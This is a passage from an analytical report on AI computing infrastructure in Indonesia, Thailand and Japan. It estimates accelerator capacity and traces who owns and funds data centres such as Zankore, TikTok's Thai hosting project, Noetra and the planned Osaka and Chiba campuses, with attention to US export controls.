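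Indosat's most ambitious venture is Zankore, which it launched in August 2026 with Ooredoo, Nokia and Nvidia. Zankore aims for 1 GW of computing capacity, nearly twice Indonesia's present total, and promised about 200 MW of Nvidia GB300 chips in the first half of 2027, according to The Jakarta Post's *Indosat launches Zankore by Indosat to serve Asia-Pacific's AI demand* (2026). By September the planned first stage had shrunk to 100 MW. Ooredoo owns 49% of Zankore, according to Reuters' *Zankore, soutenue par Ooredoo, lève 3,1 milliards de dollars*.

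The first 100 MW would be a big step for Indonesia. If that is IT load, there would be room for about 45,000 GB300s, equivalent to 114,000 H100s and more than Oracle has in Batam. If it includes cooling, the number is nearly 30% lower. Zankore arranged a loan of up to US$3.1 billion, enough to cover the roughly US$2.6 billion that the servers and networking would cost at Epoch AI's rate. But it has not yet drawn on the loan, and banks have stopped signing up to share it, according to *New US chip curbs prompt tighter bank scrutiny*, a Reuters report of 4 December (The Jakarta Post, 2026).

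It is also unclear whom Zankore will serve. At the launch, the communications minister, Meutya Hafid, spoke of "sovereign AI infrastructure" that would benefit Indonesian businesses and society. Yet the chips bought with the loan are for American financial technology firms, according to Hindustan Times' *$3.1 billion AI chip loan backed by Nvidia stalls amid scrutiny*, which cites people familiar with the deal. Nvidia had also agreed to buy any unsold computing up to 100 MW for six years, although the terms were not final. If that agreement goes through and Zankore finds no customers, Nvidia could be the main user. Zankore might still serve Indonesian customers in later stages.

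Indosat is also a partner in a much smaller project. Raia Grid, its joint venture with the Arsari Group, was due to start assembling 140 to 150 Nvidia GPUs in Purwakarta, West Java, in December 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Indonesian police find empty server racks during raid on Megaspeed subsidiary* (2026). That is about enough to fill two of Nvidia's 72-GPU racks. Arsari belongs to Hashim Djojohadikusumo, the brother of President Prabowo Subianto.

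Telkom mainly provides data centre buildings. Its subsidiary NeutraDC sells colocation, which means space, power and cooling for servers that the customers own. Danantara, the investment fund that the government set up in 2025 to hold its companies, has the state's majority stake in Telkom. Through Danantara and INA, the Indonesian state has invested in two of the operators at Nongsa, but neither stake gives it ownership of the tenants' accelerators.

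The big cloud companies own the servers in their Jakarta regions (groups of data centres that customers see as one location), but they do not publish how many accelerators each region has. A national chip count that left out these companies would be too low, possibly by a lot, since Microsoft alone pledged US$1.7 billion in 2024 for cloud and AI in Indonesia.

Trade figures don't show how many AI chips are in Indonesia. The country imported US$3.3 billion of semiconductors between January and July 2026, 21.8% more than a year earlier, according to The Business Times' *Indonesia assesses impact of new US chip controls on data centre investment* (2026). That total covers every kind of chip, and an accelerator that arrives inside a server may count as a computer instead. Imported chips may also leave the country. An unnamed senior official told The Straits Times that most of the Nvidia hardware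 bought by Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had probably gone to Indonesia, and that investigators believed much of it then went on to China. The official also said police had searched the company's Indonesian arm and found server racks but no GPUs. The day after that report, the police said they had received a request from the FBI but had not yet searched anything.

### What slows the building

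*Indonesia's data center push gains ground, but faces execution test* (Khalisha, 2026) reports that companies in the industry warned in September 2026 of bottlenecks in importing equipment and delays in building infrastructure. Both problems matter more for AI halls than for ordinary ones. A hall full of accelerators needs large transformers, switchgear and liquid-cooling equipment, much of it made abroad, and one late shipment can delay the opening of an otherwise finished building. The delay is expensive if the chips have already arrived, because they lose value while they sit unused.

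Power is the main constraint on data centres in Batam. If DayOne's campus at Kabil drew its full 450 MW all year, it would use about 3.9 terawatt-hours, or about 3,000 kilowatt-hours for each of the island's roughly 1.3 million people. That is about twice what the average Indonesian uses. The campus can't fill up faster than PLN Batam connects it to the grid.

Water is also scarce in Batam, which depends on reservoirs of rainwater, and data centres can use a lot of water for cooling. CNA reports that the island's supply capacity has grown only from about 3,500 to 3,850 litres a second since 2015, and that residents protested in 2024 because their taps ran for only a few hours a day. Data centre operators on the island also struggle to find skilled staff.

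Maxwell Abbott of the advisory firm Meriwether told The Business Times that investors had doubts about Indonesia's regulation and infrastructure before the American rule arrived. He thinks this leaves the country particularly exposed if Nvidia becomes more cautious about selling to the region.

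## Data centres and their owners in Thailand

Most big data centre projects in Thailand go through the Board of Investment, which offers tax breaks to companies in industries that the government wants to attract. The board reports the value of the projects that apply and of those it approves, so Thailand has far more official figures than Indonesia, though almost all of them are for planned projects.

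### The board's privileges

A company with an approved (or "promoted") project pays no corporate income tax on it for a set period, generally up to eight years, and no import duty on its machinery. A foreign company may also own the land for the project, which Thai law otherwise rarely allows, and control a service business without the licence that foreigners normally need. Renting out data halls and renting out computing are both services, so these permissions can matter to a foreign owner as much as the tax break.

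In return, a data centre operator must submit a plan for training Thai staff, and Thais must fill at least half of its executive and specialist posts within three years, according to Xinhua's *Thailand pushes to fast-track digital infrastructure projects* (2026). In late 2025 the Thailand Development Research Institute, a think tank, estimated that a 100 MW data centre costs 33 billion baht (about US$1 billion) and needs only about 50 people to run, according to bangkokbiznews' *ไทยเร่งจัดสมดุลลงทุน Data center รีเซ็ตเกณฑ์ใหม่ ยึดผลประโยชน์ประเทศ* (2026). The institute warned that Thailand could lose more than it gains, because much of the money leaves the country to pay for imported equipment.

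The board has since become more selective. A panel under the energy minister now screens data centre proposals for their power and water use before investors can apply for tax breaks, according to Zawya's *Thailand Approves $1.99 Billion in New Investment*. The board said in August that it had received no new data centre applications since April, according to Báo Mới's *Thái Lan, Malaysia đổi chiến lược hút vốn*.

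### Applications, approvals and the 1.7 trillion baht

In 2025 the Thailand Board of Investment (BOI) received 36 data centre applications worth over 728 billion baht, or about US$22 billion, according to The Nation's *BOI approves THB 96bn data centre investments for digital hub status* (2026). It approved 27 data centre and data hosting projects that year and seven more in the first quarter of 2026. A hosting project pays for servers, which may be in someone else's building. In May 2026 the board approved three projects worth 913 billion baht, more than the total value of data centre applications in 2025, according to its *Thailand Approves $29 Billion Investment Wave as Data Center Demand Surges* (2026). TikTok's servers account for 842 billion baht of that.

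The reported total is now 54 approved data centre and hosting projects worth 1.7 trillion baht (about US$51 billion), according to the Thai news site MGR Online, by way of HeadTopics' *นโยบาย Data Center ไทยเจอกระแสวนสหรัฐฯ ชะลอส่งชิป AI NVIDIA*. The board's own October release, *บีโอไอเผยคำขอลงทุน 9 เดือน* (2026), gives an almost identical figure, 1.707 trillion baht, but as the value of applications from every sector between January and September 2026, including plans for coffee and pet food factories.

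| What the figure counts | Period | Projects | Billion baht |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centre applications | 2025 | 36 | 728 |
| Data centre and hosting approvals | 2025 | 27 | 618 |
| Data centre and hosting approvals | January–March 2026 | 7 | 97 |
| Data centre and hosting approvals | May 2026 | 3 | 913 |
| Data centre approvals, without hosting | 2024 to August 2026 | 42 | 750 |
| Data centre and hosting approvals, reported total | Not stated | 54 | 1,700 |
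| Applications, digital sector | January–September 2026 | 139 | 1,170 |
| Applications, all sectors | January–September 2026 | 1,954 | 1,707 |
| Approvals, all sectors | January–September 2026 | 1,951 | 1,513 |

The match between the two totals looks like a coincidence. The board cannot have approved 1.7 trillion baht of data centres in those nine months, because its approvals in all sectors came to less (last line of the table, from Fakti.bg's *Thailand's investment boom accelerates*). The 54 projects must therefore include earlier approvals. Approvals from 2025, the first quarter of 2026 and May 2026 add up to 37 projects and 1.63 trillion baht. The remaining 17 projects, worth about 70 billion baht, were presumably approved in 2024 and the summer of 2026.

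Starting from the board's August count gives nearly the same result. That count covered 42 data centres worth 750 billion baht. Adding TikTok's project brings the sum to 1.59 trillion baht, and 11 smaller hosting projects could account for the rest. The reported total is therefore plausible as the sum of approvals over two or three years.

Reports often confuse investment applications, approved projects and existing data centres. *Data Center Investments under Thailand's Updated Incentive Criteria*, a guide by the law firm Tilleke & Gibbins, gives 1.87 trillion baht as the value of projects the Board of Investment approved in 2025. In The Nation's *Data centres drive BOI surge as 2025 investment value hits Bt1.876trn* (2026), the board's secretary-general gives the same amount as the value of that year's applications. The summary at the top of The Straits Times' *Thailand sets new rules for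 data centres as applications surge* (2026) counts the 42 promoted projects, with 3,400 MW of IT load, as data centres that Thailand already had in February.

A promotion certificate comes between approval and construction, and The Nation calls it "the step closest to actual investment". The board issued certificates worth 383 billion baht across all sectors in the first quarter of 2026, while it received more than 1 trillion baht of applications, according to Thailand.go.th's *Thailand's BOI Investment Applications Surge Past 1 Trillion Baht in Q1 2026*. Even approved projects can stall. When the board approved four data centres worth US$3.1 billion, it also took steps to revive US$9.2 billion of earlier investments that had stalled, partly for lack of power, according to Profit's *Thailand approves $3.1 billion in data centre projects*.

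### Empty halls and working ones

The 42 data centres average about US$6.6 million per megawatt of IT load. That is close to JPMorgan's figure of US$7 million for building costs in Malaysia, and far below Epoch AI's estimate of US$38 million for an AI data centre complete with servers. The board has therefore mostly approved spending on buildings, power systems and cooling. At Epoch's rate, AI servers for all 3,400 MW would cost about another US$88 billion, four times the value of the 42 projects.

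Some of those halls may never hold accelerators, and few of them are open yet. The Thaiger's *Nvidia pauses AI server shipments to Thailand over US export rule* cites CNBC's count of more than 60 working data centres and roughly 30 under construction. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Thailand Overhauls Its Data Center Regulatory Framework* (2026) reports that a new government policy committee found 49 under construction and 117 awaiting permission when it paused them all in September. The committee's construction count may be higher because it included smaller sites, since the national framework that the cabinet approved in November covers anything from 0.5 MW upwards.

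The IT load in service is harder to establish than the number of sites, because the board's 3,400 MW refers to promoted projects. Jakarta's data centres average less than 6 MW each. If Thailand's 60 were similar, they would total about 360 MW, roughly a tenth of the promoted load. This is a rough guess, and two or three large new campuses would make it badly wrong.

There is no good count of accelerators in Thailand either. The board's figures combine AI servers with ordinary ones, and MGR Online urged the government to work out which promoted projects depend on advanced American chips, which suggests that officials did not know. Import statistics would not provide a reliable count because Thailand also manufactures servers, and many of the accelerators that enter the country may leave inside finished machines. The Canadian company Celestica, for example, has applied for promotion to make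 AI servers there.

In July 2026 the board approved a plan by Datasection (Thailand), a subsidiary of the Japanese company Datasection, to spend 7.8 billion baht (US$235 million) on GPU servers in Bangkok and neighbouring Pathum Thani. At Epoch's figure of US$26 million per megawatt for servers and networking, the money would equip about 9 MW, enough for some 4,000 of Nvidia's B300s. Those would be equivalent to about 10,000 H100s, or an eighth of Oracle's site in Batam. The servers may not be in place yet.

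### TikTok's approval

TikTok System (Thailand) Co., Ltd. holds the largest approval, worth 842 billion baht (about US$25 billion). That is half of the reported 1.7 trillion baht and more than four times the 200 billion baht that Amazon has announced as a long-term plan for the country. The approval lets TikTok install servers in three provinces with the board's tax privileges. Because it is a hosting project, TikTok can put the servers in halls that other companies build, and some of those halls may well be among the 42 promoted data centres. In that case, the servers and the halls are separate investments in the same megawatts of capacity.

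The board had already approved a TikTok hosting project of about 127 billion baht in January 2025. If the new amount includes that earlier one, the total for all 54 projects is about 127 billion baht too high.

The approval does not license the import of any particular chip. TikTok System (Thailand) is a subsidiary of ByteDance, which has its headquarters in Beijing, so it was subject to the American controls long before Thailand was on the list of destinations that need a licence.

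That makes the size of the investment puzzling. US$25 billion would buy enough AI servers for nearly 1 GW of data centre capacity. Without licences, TikTok could spend the money on ordinary servers, which store and stream video, or on less powerful accelerators that the controls don't cover. It could also rent accelerators from another company, but those would normally count as that company's investment. US$25 billion seems far more than a video app needs for its users in Thailand, so the servers are probably meant to serve other countries too.

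TikTok's project also distorts the official statistics on where the money comes from. Singapore was the largest source of foreign applications in the first nine months of 2026, with 1.165 trillion baht, while China had 63 billion. TikTok probably applied in the first quarter, when total applications jumped. Its project is 13 times the size of China's total, so the board must have recorded it under another country, almost certainly Singapore, where TikTok has a head office.

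### Who owns the data centres

The board looked past the country of registration and traced each of the 42 data centre projects to its ultimate parent, so its results are a better guide to ownership than the investment statistics. Thai groups own 15 of the projects, Chinese groups 10, American groups five, Emirati groups four and Japanese groups two. The other six apparently belong to one group each from Malaysia, Hong Kong, Singapore, India, Australia and France. The count appears to leave out the largest investment, TikTok's servers, because they are a hosting project.

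The American cloud companies generally own the servers they use. Amazon Web Services opened its Thai region in January 2025. Google's promoted project is a 32.8 billion baht data centre in Chonburi, an industrial province south-east of Bangkok. Microsoft has also committed to building in Thailand. As in Jakarta, these companies do not publish how many of their servers contain accelerators.

Thai groups mainly supply buildings, often with a foreign partner. True IDC, part of the Charoen Pokphand conglomerate, won approval in January 2026 for three projects in Chonburi and neighbouring Samut Prakan, costing 45.3 billion baht in total for 223 MW of IT load. That is about US$6 million per megawatt, which covers the halls but not the servers, so True IDC's customers will decide what to install in the halls. In the same round, a joint venture of the Thai energy company Gulf, the Thai mobile operator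 AIS and Singapore's Singtel won approval for two projects totalling 120 MW and 37.2 billion baht. The round also included Stellar DC, a 25 MW, 8.1 billion baht venture between the Thai construction group STECON and Singapore's SC Zeus Data Centers.

Siam AI is a GPU cloud and an Nvidia partner. The licence that Thai buyers have needed since 19 November 2026 matters more to Siam AI than to True IDC, because Siam AI's main product is accelerators, while a Thai landlord can wait for its tenants to obtain their own licences.

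DAMAC Digital of Dubai has approvals for an 84 MW data centre and a 200 MW one. It won the second approval in the same May round as TikTok. The third project in that round was a 134 MW data centre by Bridge, a Singapore-based operator backed by the American investment firm Bain Capital. Singaporean companies are more prominent in Thailand than the board's count of parent companies suggests, because they often own part of a venture or run it for an owner based elsewhere. These companies also include GPU clouds such as Megaspeed. The United States put Megaspeed's Thai subsidiary on its Entity List (a list of companies that need a licence to receive American goods) in November 2026.

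The Japanese owners are fewer and their businesses differ. Telehouse, KDDI's data centre brand, runs a site in Bangkok and advertises its connections to other networks. Its managing director in Thailand, Ken Miyashita, does not expect the American controls to affect the country's data centres directly, according to udn's *美國收緊AI晶片管制 駐泰業者：部分投資案暫停、對前景仍樂觀*. That may be true of Telehouse, but it is unlikely to be true of Datasection, whose Thai project consists of GPU servers.

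Chinese groups have some of the largest projects. In March 2025, the board approved a 300 MW data centre by Beijing Haoyang Cloud & Data Technology, nearly four times the average size of the 42. Chinese demand is larger still. In the same udn report, a regional manager at CESE2, a Chinese engineering contractor, attributes Thailand's recent data centre growth mainly to Chinese customers, though he may overestimate their share because his own clients are probably mostly Chinese.

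A Thai distributor's account also supports this. SIS Distribution, which makes about half its sales from American brands, told MGR Online that it had turned down orders and rental requests for AI servers worth between 1 billion and 10 billion baht after finding that the real user or its parent had links to China. SIS is one careful distributor, and some of the customers it refused may have found another supplier.

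### How much is linked to China

The Singaporean bank OCBC estimated on 19 November 2026 that projects linked to China make up about 38.4% of Thailand's approved data centre capacity, according to HeadTopics' *สหรัฐฯ ปิดกั้นการเข้าถึงชิป AI ในไทยและอาเซียน*, another summary of an MGR Online story. OCBC counts a project as linked if it originates with a Chinese business, has Chinese shareholders or has a Chinese company as its main customer. That share of the board's 3,400 MW would be about 1,300 MW.

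The board classifies projects by parent company, and Chinese groups are the parents of only 10 of 42 projects, or 24%. This share is lower than OCBC's partly because a 300 MW campus counts as one project in the board's figures but has much more weight in OCBC's. The rest of the difference is probably due to how the two treat customers. If a Thai company owned a data hall and ByteDance used all of it, the board would count the hall as Thai, while OCBC would count it as linked to China.

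OCBC's definition is more useful for judging who will use the chips, but it is harder to apply. Contracts between operators and tenants are usually private, so the bank must have relied partly on announcements and its own judgement, and a figure with a decimal point is more precise than this method allows. The definition also counts each project as either entirely linked or not linked at all. A hall counts in full if a Chinese tenant takes 60% of it, but not at all if that tenant takes 30% and an American company takes the rest. *US AI Chip Curbs Test Thailand's Data Centre Pipeline and Regional Lenders* (Thailand Business News, 2026) gives estimates of about 32% to 63% for Southeast Asia as a whole.

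OCBC's 38.4% estimate also differs from the share of capacity that American rules would shut out. A data centre in Chonburi with a minority Chinese shareholder and only American tenants could count as linked to China in the estimate but fall outside BIS's restrictions on Chinese groups, which depend on where the ultimate parent has its headquarters.

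## Data centres and their owners in Japan

Japan's data centre industry is much older than Indonesia's or Thailand's. Telecoms companies, IT firms and trading houses built it for domestic customers, and the American cloud companies arrived early, starting with Amazon Web Services' Tokyo region in 2011. Foreign investors often took a Japanese partner. The trading house Mitsubishi formed a joint venture with the American company Digital Realty in 2017. Mitsui, a rival trading house, planned in 2021 to invest 300 billion yen (then US$2.7 billion), partly through a fund with Canada's national pension investor, according to Nikkei Asia's *Mitsui to invest $2.7bn to develop data centers in Japan by 2026*.

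Foreign owners no longer need a local partner. In 2024 the American investment firm Blackstone led the purchase of AirTrunk, the largest operator on Baxtel's Japanese list. In June 2026 Blackstone announced plans to invest US$30 billion in Japanese AI data centres over the next few years, according to *Крупнейший энергогенератор Японии построит ЦОД на 400 МВт* (2026), from the Russian tech site iXBT. Several companies building in Batam and Thailand are also active in Japan, including DayOne, Princeton Digital Group, Digital Edge and SC Zeus.

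### Capacity in Tokyo and Kansai

Seven operators, including NTT, Equinix, AirTrunk and Colt, together had more than 1 GW in service at the end of 2025, according to *Japan Colocation Data Center Portfolio Analysis Report 2025-2028* (2025), the summary of a commercial database. That is nearly twice the official figure for all of Indonesia, and it excludes the data centres that hyperscalers run for themselves. Operators opened seven sites totalling over 200 MW during 2025 and had another 1.2 GW planned or under construction.

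Forecasts of demand are far higher. Japan's grid coordination body expects data centres to need 6.16 GW by fiscal 2034, about 13 times their demand in fiscal 2025, according to The Japan News' *TEPCO Plans to Make Data Centers New Core Business by Fy27* (2025). This implies demand of only about 470 MW in fiscal 2025, less than half the capacity that the seven operators alone had in service. Either data centres use much less power than their capacity allows, or the body counts only newer sites, in which case "13 times" overstates the growth. Yukio Kani, who runs the power company JERA, expects new AI-related demand in Greater Tokyo alone to reach 15 GW within about a decade, according to Freedom Bunker's *Days After Trump’s “Tremendous Tax” Threat* (2026), a reposted news story. JERA sells electricity in Tokyo, so Kani has a commercial reason to forecast high demand.

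More than 60% of Japan's data centres are in the Tokyo area. Kansai, the region around Osaka, Kyoto and Kobe, has 1.16 million square metres of data centre floor space, 25% of the national total, according to UA.News' *Kansai data centers occupy a quarter of Japan's total area*, which summarises a Japan Times report. Companies use Kansai partly as a backup in case an earthquake hits the capital. Otherwise, data centres are concentrated mostly because customers want short delays. In 2021, a Mitsui official told Nikkei Asia that cloud services tended to be poor for users more than 35 km from the data centre.

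Floor area is a poor guide to where the accelerators are. Princeton Digital Group's site in Saitama, north of Tokyo, fits 96 MW of IT load into 59,000 square metres, according to Capacity's *Data Centre of the Month*. At that density, Japan's 4.6 million square metres would hold about 7.5 GW, several times any plausible figure for current capacity. Most of the space must therefore be in older halls that couldn't power or cool racks of AI servers without a refit.

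### Sites that already have power

The industry ministry, METI, estimates that a data centre takes one or two years to build and a new power source one to 15 years, according to IT Masters Mag's *Dell, RHAELM y Jera idean modelo para centro de datos de AI*. New transmission lines also take a long time to build. 総務省・経済産業省's *ワット・ビット連携官民懇談会WG 事務局説明資料* (2025), a briefing by the communications and industry ministries, attributes the rising cost and duration of grid works to ever larger connection requests from data centres.

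Developers have responded by looking for sites that already have electricity, such as disused factories. KDDI and SoftBank, two of Japan's big three telecoms groups, each bought part of Sharp's former display plant in Sakai, near Osaka. A plant of that size has a large grid connection and neighbours who are used to industry.

Data centres can also be built on a power station's land, where they can take electricity straight from the generators ("behind the meter") and avoid the queue for a grid connection. JERA, which generates about a third of Japan's electricity, has been trying to attract data centre companies since at least June 2025, when it agreed to study sites with Sakura Internet, a Japanese cloud company. Part of the appeal is that JERA imports natural gas as a liquid at about −160°C and has to warm it before burning it, so a data centre next door could use the cold for cooling,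 according to Rigzone's *SAKURA Internet, JERA Explore Building Data Centers*. Tokyo Electric Power (TEPCO), which owns half of JERA, plans to make data centres one of its core businesses from fiscal 2027.

Other projects are moving to the regions. AI work tolerates delay better than most cloud services, so sites far from Tokyo have become realistic, according to an article in the property journal *ARES* (2026). Hokkaido, the northern island, has cool air, land and wind power. In July 2026, the Hokkaido city of Ishikari formed a consortium with 11 companies, including Sakura Internet, to develop data centres that run on renewable energy. In Akita, on the north-west coast of the main island, developers are building what UA.News calls the country's largest data centre, which will open in 2030 at the earliest.

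The government offers a small subsidy for data centres outside the Tokyo and Osaka areas. It has set aside 20.9 billion yen (about US$130 million) for fiscal 2026 to 2030 to cover half the cost of data centres and internet exchanges there, according to *データセンターの地方分散、総務省が補助の窓口団体を決定* (春夏冬, 2026). At Epoch AI's rate of US$12 million per megawatt for the building, land and utility works, that would support about 22 MW in all, with companies paying the other half.

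Opposition from residents is a newer reason for data centre owners to leave the Tokyo suburbs. PAG, a Hong Kong asset manager, owns two 31-metre-tall data centres opposite family houses in Kashiwa, north-east of the capital. Neighbours complain about noise and fumes from tests of the backup generators. Residents of nearby Inzai have gone to court over a Colt project, according to The Straits Times' *Japan’s data centre boom faces growing revolt from urban residents*. The government intends to finish an action plan on such disputes by the end of 2026.

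### What Japanese companies already run

KDDI's data centre in Sakai is the clearest example of a large AI site in operation. It opened in January 2026, seven months after KDDI named its server supplier. KDDI, a Japanese company, is both the landlord and the GPU cloud provider, since it runs the building and rents out the Nvidia chips inside. It also offers Google's Gemini models to domestic customers over its own lines, separate from the public internet, according to The Japan News' *KDDI Opens AI Data Center at Former Sharp Plant in Osaka Prefecture* (2026). Hospitals, for example, could use an American model without sending patient records abroad.

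The site's 48 MW power intake also has to run the cooling. At a peak PUE of 1.4, about 34 MW would reach the computers, enough for about 39,000 H100e if the site were filled with Nvidia's B300s. If all 48 MW were IT load, the figure would be 55,000. The real number is probably lower. KDDI chose Nvidia's GB200 racks, according to RCR Wireless' *KDDI, HPE partner to launch advanced AI data center in Japan* (2025), but has not published how many it installed.

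The state helped to pay for several other groups of accelerators. METI approved subsidies of up to 72.5 billion yen for five companies in April 2024, and up to 42.1 billion yen for SoftBank the following month:

| Recipient | Maximum subsidy, billion yen |
|---|---|
| Sakura Internet | 50.1 |
| SoftBank | 42.1 |
| KDDI | 10.2 |
| Highreso, a GPU cloud | 7.7 |
| Rutilea, an AI company | 2.5 |
| GMO Internet | 1.9 |

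Both leading recipients had received smaller awards in 2023, 6.8 billion yen for Sakura Internet and 5.3 billion for SoftBank. These sums are upper limits, and the ministry pays the money out as the companies spend.

Sakura Internet started with 2,000 H100s at its data centre in Ishikari. It has a subsidised plan to reach about 10,000 GPUs by the end of 2027, with a combined speed of 18.9 exaflops (billion billion calculations a second), equivalent to about 19,000 H100s. SoftBank announced in July 2025 that it had already installed more than 10,000 GPUs, including over 4,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, with a combined speed of 13.7 exaflops, or about 14,000 H100s.

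SoftBank's next sites are much larger. It paid about 100 billion yen for its part of the Sharp plant and has been building at Tomakomai, in Hokkaido, since October 2024, according to Asahi Kasei's *ARC Watching* newsletter (2025). The two sites would together have 450 MW, more than nine times the power at KDDI's site if that figure includes cooling, as KDDI's does. The state subsidised chips in 2024 but may not pay to fill these halls, and SoftBank is likely to need outside tenants.

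### Noetra

Noetra is the largest state-funded project. SoftBank, Sony, NEC and Honda lead the company, which has 44 investors. Noetra and AIST, a national research institute, won a public tender to run FRONTia, METI's programme to develop AI models for robots and factories.

FRONTia's initial funding is 387.3 billion yen (about US$2.4 billion), more than three times the combined subsidies METI approved for GPU companies in April and May 2024. The total could reach 1 trillion yen by fiscal 2030, but the additional money depends on annual reviews, according to TechSpot's *Japan's first national AI factory will use 27,500 GPUs*.

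The 382 racks that Noetra needs for its 27,500 Rubin GPUs would cost US$1.9 billion to US$2.7 billion at the prices TechSpot gives. The initial award would therefore roughly pay for the racks, leaving little or nothing for the building, electricity and researchers. If a review goes badly, Noetra would probably have to buy fewer chips or ask its shareholders for more money.

Noetra does not yet have a data centre. It plans to start building one in April 2027 and open it in June 2028, according to Verdict's *Nvidia and Noetra join Japan in launching national AI infrastructure*. Its first model, for language and reasoning, is due by March 2027, before construction starts, so Noetra must train it on someone else's computers, probably SoftBank's.

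Control of the finished site should be simpler than in Batam or Bangkok. Japanese companies will own the chips, a Japanese ministry will provide much of the money, and the main user will be Noetra, which plans to share the finished models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) widely with Japanese developers. The project still depends on an American supplier, Nvidia, for its chips.

### American tenants and the Osaka plan

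American cloud companies have owned computing in Japan longer than any other foreign companies. In January 2024, Amazon Web Services said it would invest 2.26 trillion yen there by 2027, about US$15 billion at the time. That April, Microsoft pledged US$2.9 billion over two years, and Oracle pledged more than US$8 billion over ten. All three amounts cover ordinary cloud servers as well as accelerators, and newer commitments have probably overtaken them.

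American AI developers now want dedicated sites in Japan. In October 2026, NTT Data, part of the telecoms group NTT, was in the final stages of talks to build a data centre in Osaka for Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models. According to CNA's *NTT Data in final talks to build Anthropic's first data centre*, a Reuters summary of a report in the Nikkei newspaper, the site would draw up to 500 MW of power, cost up to 1 trillion yen (US$6.3 billion) to build and partly open as early as 2028. The companies want to sign by the end of March 2027. NTT declined to comment, and reports in late November still described the deal as under negotiation.

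Anthropic's campus would be far bigger than NTT Data's existing business in Osaka. In 2025 NTT Data expected to have three data centres there totalling about 70 MW, including two it had yet to build, according to RCR Wireless's *NTT DATA expands data center footprint with new land deals* (2025). The campus would add nearly a third to the company's worldwide capacity of a little over 1,600 MW.

The planned site is on the coast south of the city. Kansai has more spare power than Tokyo and shorter waits for a grid connection, but even there the first buildings may have to run on fuel cells, according to 오's article for the Korean news agency Newspim, *앤스로픽, NTT와 오사카에 日 최대 규모 데이터센터 건설 추진*. The article also puts the total cost, including servers, at several trillion yen. This is plausible because the computers would get about 360 MW at a peak PUE of 1.4, and at Epoch AI's rate of US$26 million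 per megawatt, servers and networking would add about US$9 billion, or 1.5 trillion yen.

Neither report identifies who would buy those servers. Anthropic could own them, or rent them from a cloud company that puts them in NTT Data's building. In the second case, the site would have a Japanese landlord and an American tenant, and a third company would own the servers, which are the most expensive part.

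### The power station at Chiba

JERA, the American computer maker Dell and RHAELM, a British developer, signed a memorandum on 1 October 2026 for a 400 MW data centre beside JERA's gas-fired power station in Chiba, near Tokyo. JERA would provide the land and supply power for 15 to 25 years. Dell would provide the server racks, and RHAELM would finance, build and run the data centre. The first phase is due in 2028 and the last in 2029, according to CNA's *JERA teams up with Dell, RHAELM on Japan's AI infrastructure*.

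The project is at an early stage. The memorandum covers a basic concept and a feasibility study, according to *JERA・Dell・RHAELMの3社、発電所直結AIデータセンター整備で覚書を締結* (2026) in the Japanese trade publication クラウド Watch. RHAELM was formerly called Sovereign AI, according to the same article. According to the companies' release, reprinted in Power Online's *JERA, Dell Technologies And RHAELM Sign Mou To Accelerate National-Scale AI Infrastructure*, the American investment firm Apollo "intends" to finance RHAELM's part, which is a weaker commitment than a loan agreement.

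The budget is more than US$15 billion for land, electrical works, buildings and AI equipment, according to Exame (2026). At Epoch AI's all-in rate of US$38 million per megawatt, 400 MW of IT load would cost about US$15 billion. But JERA's 400 MW appears to be the supply for the whole site, including cooling, which would leave under 300 MW for the computers. Building in Japan may therefore cost more than Epoch's average, as the Osaka figures also suggest. The US$140 billion in some headlines is a Financial Times estimate for a possible nationwide expansion. The companies have not confirmed the figure, and none of it is public money.

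RHAELM has no announced tenant. In late November, Kani told Nikkei that JERA was in talks with Anthropic, Meta, Amazon, Microsoft and Google about data centres near its power stations. A JERA spokesperson said more cautiously that RHAELM handled the marketing and had told JERA it was talking to several hyperscalers, according to The Straits Times' *Japan’s JERA enters talks with Anthropic, Meta to build data centres*. The companies may be comparing several sites, so the talks could easily produce one contract or none.

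American politics is a further risk to both projects. On 20 November, President Trump threatened a "tremendous tax" on American companies that build data centres abroad, according to Freedom Bunker. His remarks included no rate or date, and it is unclear whether such a tax would apply in Osaka, where a Japanese company would build the data centre and the American company would be its customer.

Chinese companies also use accelerators in Japan. Tencent is a tenant of Datasection, a Japanese GPU cloud. Datasection began receiving B300 servers at a Japanese data centre in July 2026, according to Telecompaper's *DataSection deploys Nvidia B300 GPU servers to Japan's first AI data centre*.

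### The 32.7 trillion yen target

The government's target is 32.7 trillion yen (about US$206 billion) of combined public and private investment in data centres, cloud computing and batteries by fiscal 2035, 오 reports. The three form a single item in *戦略17分野における「主要な製品・技術等」の官民投資ロードマップ（案）* (2026), the draft investment roadmap that the Cabinet Office published on 21 July. The roadmap covers 62 groups of products and technologies.

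According to a Cabinet Office annex, officials generally arrived at the roadmap's totals by interviewing the main companies and industry groups about their investment plans and expectations, then adding up the answers. The 32.7 trillion yen is therefore closer to a forecast of what companies will spend than to a budget. Noetra's 1 trillion yen, the largest public commitment to AI computing so far, would be 3% of that total even if every annual review goes well.

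If all the money went into AI data centres at Epoch AI's rate, it would pay for about 5.4 GW of IT load. Some of the money will go to batteries and ordinary cloud servers, so the real figure would be lower.

### State-funded and foreign capacity compared

The table compares the main projects by site power, including cooling. The Chiba and Osaka estimates assume a peak PUE of 1.4 and halls filled with Rubin chips, each with 3.6 kW of IT load and equivalent to 8.8 H100e. KDDI's figure is the upper limit for B300s.

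| Project | Main source of money or demand | State in early December 2026 | Site power | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SoftBank's existing clusters | SoftBank, with state subsidy | Running | Not published | 14,000 |
| KDDI, Sakai | KDDI | Running | 48 MW | Up to 39,000 |
| Noetra | State and Japanese companies | Construction due in April 2027 | 140 MW | 240,000 |
| JERA and RHAELM, Chiba | Foreign investors; no tenant yet | Feasibility study | 400 MW | 700,000 |
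| NTT Data, Osaka | Anthropic | In negotiation | 500 MW | 870,000 |

The two projects that depend on foreign money or tenants, in Chiba and Osaka, would have more than six times Noetra's power and about six and a half times its computing capacity. But neither has any accelerators in service yet and they may never be built at full size, whereas the state has already helped to put thousands of accelerators into service.

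Only Osaka would clearly pass today's frontier-class threshold of 750,000 H100e. Chiba would just miss it, or just pass if RHAELM lowered its peak PUE to the 1.2 that Epoch AI assumes for hyperscalers. Noetra's cluster could train a capable robotics model but would be much smaller than those the largest American developers use. Osaka is also the only one of the three with a single prospective foreign customer, Anthropic, although Anthropic might use it mostly to answer queries from Japanese customers and train its models elsewhere.

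None of these sites would be frontier-class when they opened, because the threshold is likely to be nearer 2.7 million H100e in 2028. To reach that, the Osaka site would need chips with three times the computing per watt of the Rubin, which has roughly twice that of the B300.

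## Who controls rented chips

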